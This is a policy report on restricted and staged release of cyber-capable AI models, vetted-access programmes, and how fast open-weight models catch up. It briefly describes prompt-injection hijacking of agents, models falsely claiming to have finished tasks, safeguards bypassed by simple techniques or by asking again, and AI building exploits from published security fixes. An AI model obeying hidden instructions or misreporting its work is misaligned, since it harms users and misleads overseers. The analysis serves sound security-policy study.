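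Some safety work has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it also makes a model more useful. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. It was also the company's most robust model on an outside test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. A business that lets an agent handle its email would pay extra for that robustness.

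However, different kinds of safety don't always improve together. The same model responded badly to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A customer who wants a reliable agent might not notice or care, because those failures mostly harm other people.

Safeguards against misuse, such as retaining customer data, can conflict with what businesses consider safe. Microsoft restricted its use of Fable 5 because it objected to Anthropic's data retention, not to the model's refusals. Unlike the posts and downloads, this was a documented change in use by a large customer. Axios reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards for businesses in September. Anthropic says these protect data as well as retaining none would, while still letting it police malicious use.

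## Restricted release of the most capable models

AI companies can avoid part of the conflict between stopping attackers and serving specialists by putting strict filters on the public version of a model and offering a less filtered version to users they have vetted.

An office's approved tool is often weaker than the chatbot staff have at home, but a restricted model is usually stronger than anything available to people without access. They can't fully replace it until another developer catches up, and the effect of the restriction depends heavily on how long that takes.

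### Staged release and structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions over the next few months and the full model in November. This approach of widening access in steps while looking for harm became known as staged release. In August, two researchers named Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own replica of the full model, which people could download during the three months that OpenAI was still withholding the original.

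Staged release normally ends with anyone able to get a copy of the model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers instead keep a model on their own servers and let people use it only through a controlled service. The developer restricts what people can do with the model and has to stop them from evading the restrictions by modifying or copying it. The developer can also watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have their own copies. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Trusted-user programmes extend this by giving vetted people extra permissions.

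### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a working attack that uses a security flaw in software.

Anthropic initially gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The members include Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. They had to meet its security requirements first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands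 its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their software would do great damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Access now also depends on an application process. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through a Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through a separate one. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is preparing a system to run these checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This might satisfy companies that object to the retention rule, as Microsoft did with Fable 5.

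Everyone else can use Fable, the filtered version of the same model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 came out less than three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so the public gets most of the model's abilities quickly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic publishes only the Mythos scores for finding known software flaws and designing proteins, because Fable's safeguards interfere with those tasks.

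### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher levels of access for people who gave more evidence that they were defending computer systems, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security work, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing.

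OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals need an eligible plan, extra account security, a hardware security key and a verified identity, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes government ID. Members who don't meet the security requirements return to standard model access.

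Organisations go through a different process. They fill in the form that accompanies OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, stating who they are, their relationship with OpenAI and how they plan to use the programme. They also have to accept extra legal terms.

These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what she intends to do. A criminal with no record could pass an ID check, although using her real name would make her easier to catch. Criminals also have a strong incentive to steal a trusted account, which the security key is meant to prevent.

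### How far behind open-weight models are

Someone who can't get a restricted model may eventually be able to download one that is just as good. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, using a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

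Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

Two government bodies tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require a long series of steps, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus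 4.6, released four months before it.

Most estimates of the general lag between closed and open-weight models are shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November.

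| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, at release | 2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, on 3 December | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's cyber ability, at release | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2's cyber ability, at release | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3's cyber ability, in mid-October | 6 to 7 months |

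The lags differ partly because they were measured on different dates. Kimi's lag rose from 64 to 93 days in a month because a lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. GLM-5.3 had been available for about seven weeks when Barry measured it, so its lag at release was closer to five months.

### The useful life of a restriction

Suppose a developer restricts a model for *R* months, and an open-weight model matches it after *L* months. The restriction withholds something unavailable elsewhere for

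min(*R*, *L*) months,

meaning whichever is shorter. With a lag of 6.5 months, a four-month restriction withholds something unavailable elsewhere throughout. A 12-month restriction does so for only 6.5 months. For the remaining 5.5 months, anyone who fails the vetting can download an equivalent.

| Lag | Useful months of a 4-month restriction | Useful months of a 12-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
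| 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 4 | 4 |
| 6.5 months | 4 | 6.5 |
| 10 months | 4 | 10 |

A restriction still has some use after that, because an attacker has to run the open-weight model somewhere, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. But she can rent a server, and the cost is unlikely to stop her. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it was matching.

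The calculation covers one model, but developers keep replacing theirs. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within a few months of each other. If a developer restricts every new model for as long as the lag lasts, vetted users always have a more capable model than outsiders have. The developer has no reason to keep restricting an old model once people can download an equivalent.

### Why the true lag may be longer

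Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became publicly available, so his method ignores any time the model spent in restricted release. He points out that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. He found that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, matched Fable 5 about six months after Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview already scored as high as Fable 5 on his index in April, Ergo was between seven and eight months behind. Anthropic may also have been using Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, which would add to the lag.

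Restricting access to a model can slow rivals down. Developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, but they can't do this without access to the better model.

However, restricting a model's release doesn't guarantee a long wait before open-weight models match it. In June 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. If open-weight models had kept trailing that trend by four to seven months, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close in about five. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

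On Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was still five points ahead in October, and no open-weight model had matched it after six months. A restriction can therefore stop helping against one kind of attack while still helping against others.

### What attackers can use instead

An office worker who is denied a tool may switch to a better one, but an attacker who can't get Mythos has to settle for something worse, at least for a few months. She can use an older open-weight model, try to trick a public chatbot into helping, or do more of the work herself. Any of these may succeed, but the restriction still makes her less effective.

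A user has much less reason to want Mythos once a comparable open-weight model is available. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of them worked on the Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

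The harm this has caused is less clear. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the danger was less immediate than Anthropic feared. But victims often don't know which model an attacker used, and some attacks take months to discover. The defenders' head start may also have prevented some attacks.

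Attackers didn't need to wait for GLM-5.3. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) mentions a July attack in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face.

### Researchers without access

Vetting also excludes people who would use the model well, such as independent security researchers and small companies that can't meet the security requirements. They can use the public version, but its filters are strictest for the work they do.

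Organisations without access suffer most in the months when the restriction is most effective. Some compete with companies that have access. CrowdStrike, for example, sells security products and belonged to Project Glasswing from the start. A smaller rival outside the programme, however skilled its staff, might miss flaws that CrowdStrike could find.

When an open-weight model catches up, these researchers can switch to it and get back much of what they had lost. Employees with a poor approved tool make a similar switch, but they may expose their employer's data when they move work to a personal chatbot. A researcher who runs GLM-5.3 on her own computers sends no data to an AI company, and any flaws she finds and reports make other people safer. Her switch mainly hurts the developer, which can no longer see what she is doing. The switch also makes vetting less worthwhile for other honest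 users.

AISI's cost figures suggest that a researcher with access to both the restricted model and the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, might prefer GLM-5.2 for some jobs. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The restricted model remains better for the hardest problems, so the researcher would probably use both.

### How much of a head start defenders get

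The main argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag this way, and many supporters call the approach differential access because defenders get a capability before attackers do. Substitution doesn't undo this benefit, because a flaw that a company has fixed stays fixed when attackers get a similar model.

Anthropic says that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's researchers thought it was unclear how much Mythos Preview had contributed, because spending on the search had also surged. Organisations might have found many of the same flaws with an older model and the same budget. The researchers were more confident that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at building exploits.

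Finding a flaw protects nobody until the supplier has fixed it and users have installed the fix. If that takes three months and the lag is 6.5 months, defenders have only the first 3.5 months to find flaws that can be fixed in time. If the lag falls to four months, a drop of less than 40%, their useful search time falls by more than 70%, to one month.

Publishing a fix can also endanger users who haven't received it yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack on the unrepaired version. It succeeded for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could let a criminal steal files and passwords from someone who had only loaded a web page.

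More months of restricted access wouldn't solve this problem, because the attacker learns about the flaw from the fix. A software company can reduce the danger by delivering a fix as soon as it publishes it, or by keeping the fix private until it is ready to deliver it.

Restricted release gives organisations time, but they need to be able to use it. A large technology company can repair its own cloud service in days. A water company may depend on old equipment that it can't update without interrupting the supply, so it may need a longer head start than the current lag allows.

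### The marginal risk of openness

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They said the assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily people could improve them. They found that most of the studies of possible misuse they reviewed hadn't made this comparison properly.

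The same test applies to restricting a closed model. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security company Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. GPT-5.5 scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, although Epoch's researchers judged it well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. This evidence suggests the restriction withheld less than Anthropic's announcement implied, but still withheld something attackers would have wanted.

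Uren (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but it was premature in June, when the best open-weight model was only as good at cybersecurity as closed models from several months before Mythos Preview. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the security testing company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

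By September, the argument was much stronger. On the exploit test, an attacker who switched from GLM-5.3 to an unfiltered Mythos Preview would have succeeded in about six more of every 410 attempts, so making the older model public would have added little risk of that kind. The comparison doesn't cover Mythos 5.1 or 5.2, which are considerably better.

The marginal-risk test can miss a large total increase in risk when several developers use it in turn. Suppose five companies, one after another, each release a model that raises an attacker's success rate by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each can truthfully say its model adds little, but together they have raised the rate by ten points. The test is fair to each developer, but regulators also need to consider the total increase.

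### Rules for every developer

If one developer restricts a model and another publishes its equivalent, the obvious remedy is a common rule for both. Z.ai did briefly restrict a release on its own. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks with vetted partners, and meanwhile limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

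People need much longer than two weeks to fix software, and Z.ai couldn't withdraw the weights once they were public. A longer delay might have helped. Attackers' best alternative would probably have been Moonshot's Kimi K3. Aspen Digital describes a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI in which Kimi K3 was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the newest closed models.

A useful rule therefore needs to bind only the few developers that lead in open-weight models. Those developers are currently Chinese, so it would be difficult for the United States to bind them alone. A ban on American open-weight models would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already reached a higher score and would have remained available. American cloud companies could refuse to host Chinese models, but an attacker could still download one and run it elsewhere.

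The United States has not taken this route so far. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Mozilla makes open-source software and supports open AI, but its account of the benefits of open-weight models is reasonable. Organisations can run them privately, adapt them to local languages and keep using them when a supplier changes its terms. A permanent ban would sacrifice all of this to prevent misuse in a few areas. A required delay for models that exceed a threshold for cyber capabilities would sacrifice much less, provided that China agreed to something similar.

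Forecasts are too uncertain to set the length of such a delay in advance. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of astonishing progress. The results of AISI and CAISI's tests were less dramatic, but GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Regulators could instead keep testing the best open-weight models and end a restriction when one of them catches up with the restricted model.

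### Regional limits

AI companies also restrict models by country. OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its latest models through its developer service. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the checks to require photo ID from a permitted country, partly to keep out developers from hostile countries.

Governments can impose tighter limits. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic then restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. In September, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. A few months earlier, it had been inviting partners from more than 15 countries.

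A national limit makes vetting simpler and may be harder to evade than the limits on ChatGPT, which many scientists in China got around. Someone who wants to use Mythos needs access through an approved organisation as well as a foreign phone number or a VPN. But a hostile government has other options, such as stealing an account from an approved company or using models made by its own developers. Against China, a national limit adds little protection once GLM-5.3 can do the same job.

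The limit has a more predictable effect on defenders abroad. A European power company can't get round it without breaking the rules, and attackers can reach the company's systems from anywhere. If the company is shut out for long enough, it may turn to a Chinese open-weight model to check its software for flaws. It would be better protected than if it had done nothing, but it would be using the same model as the attackers and would have no head start.
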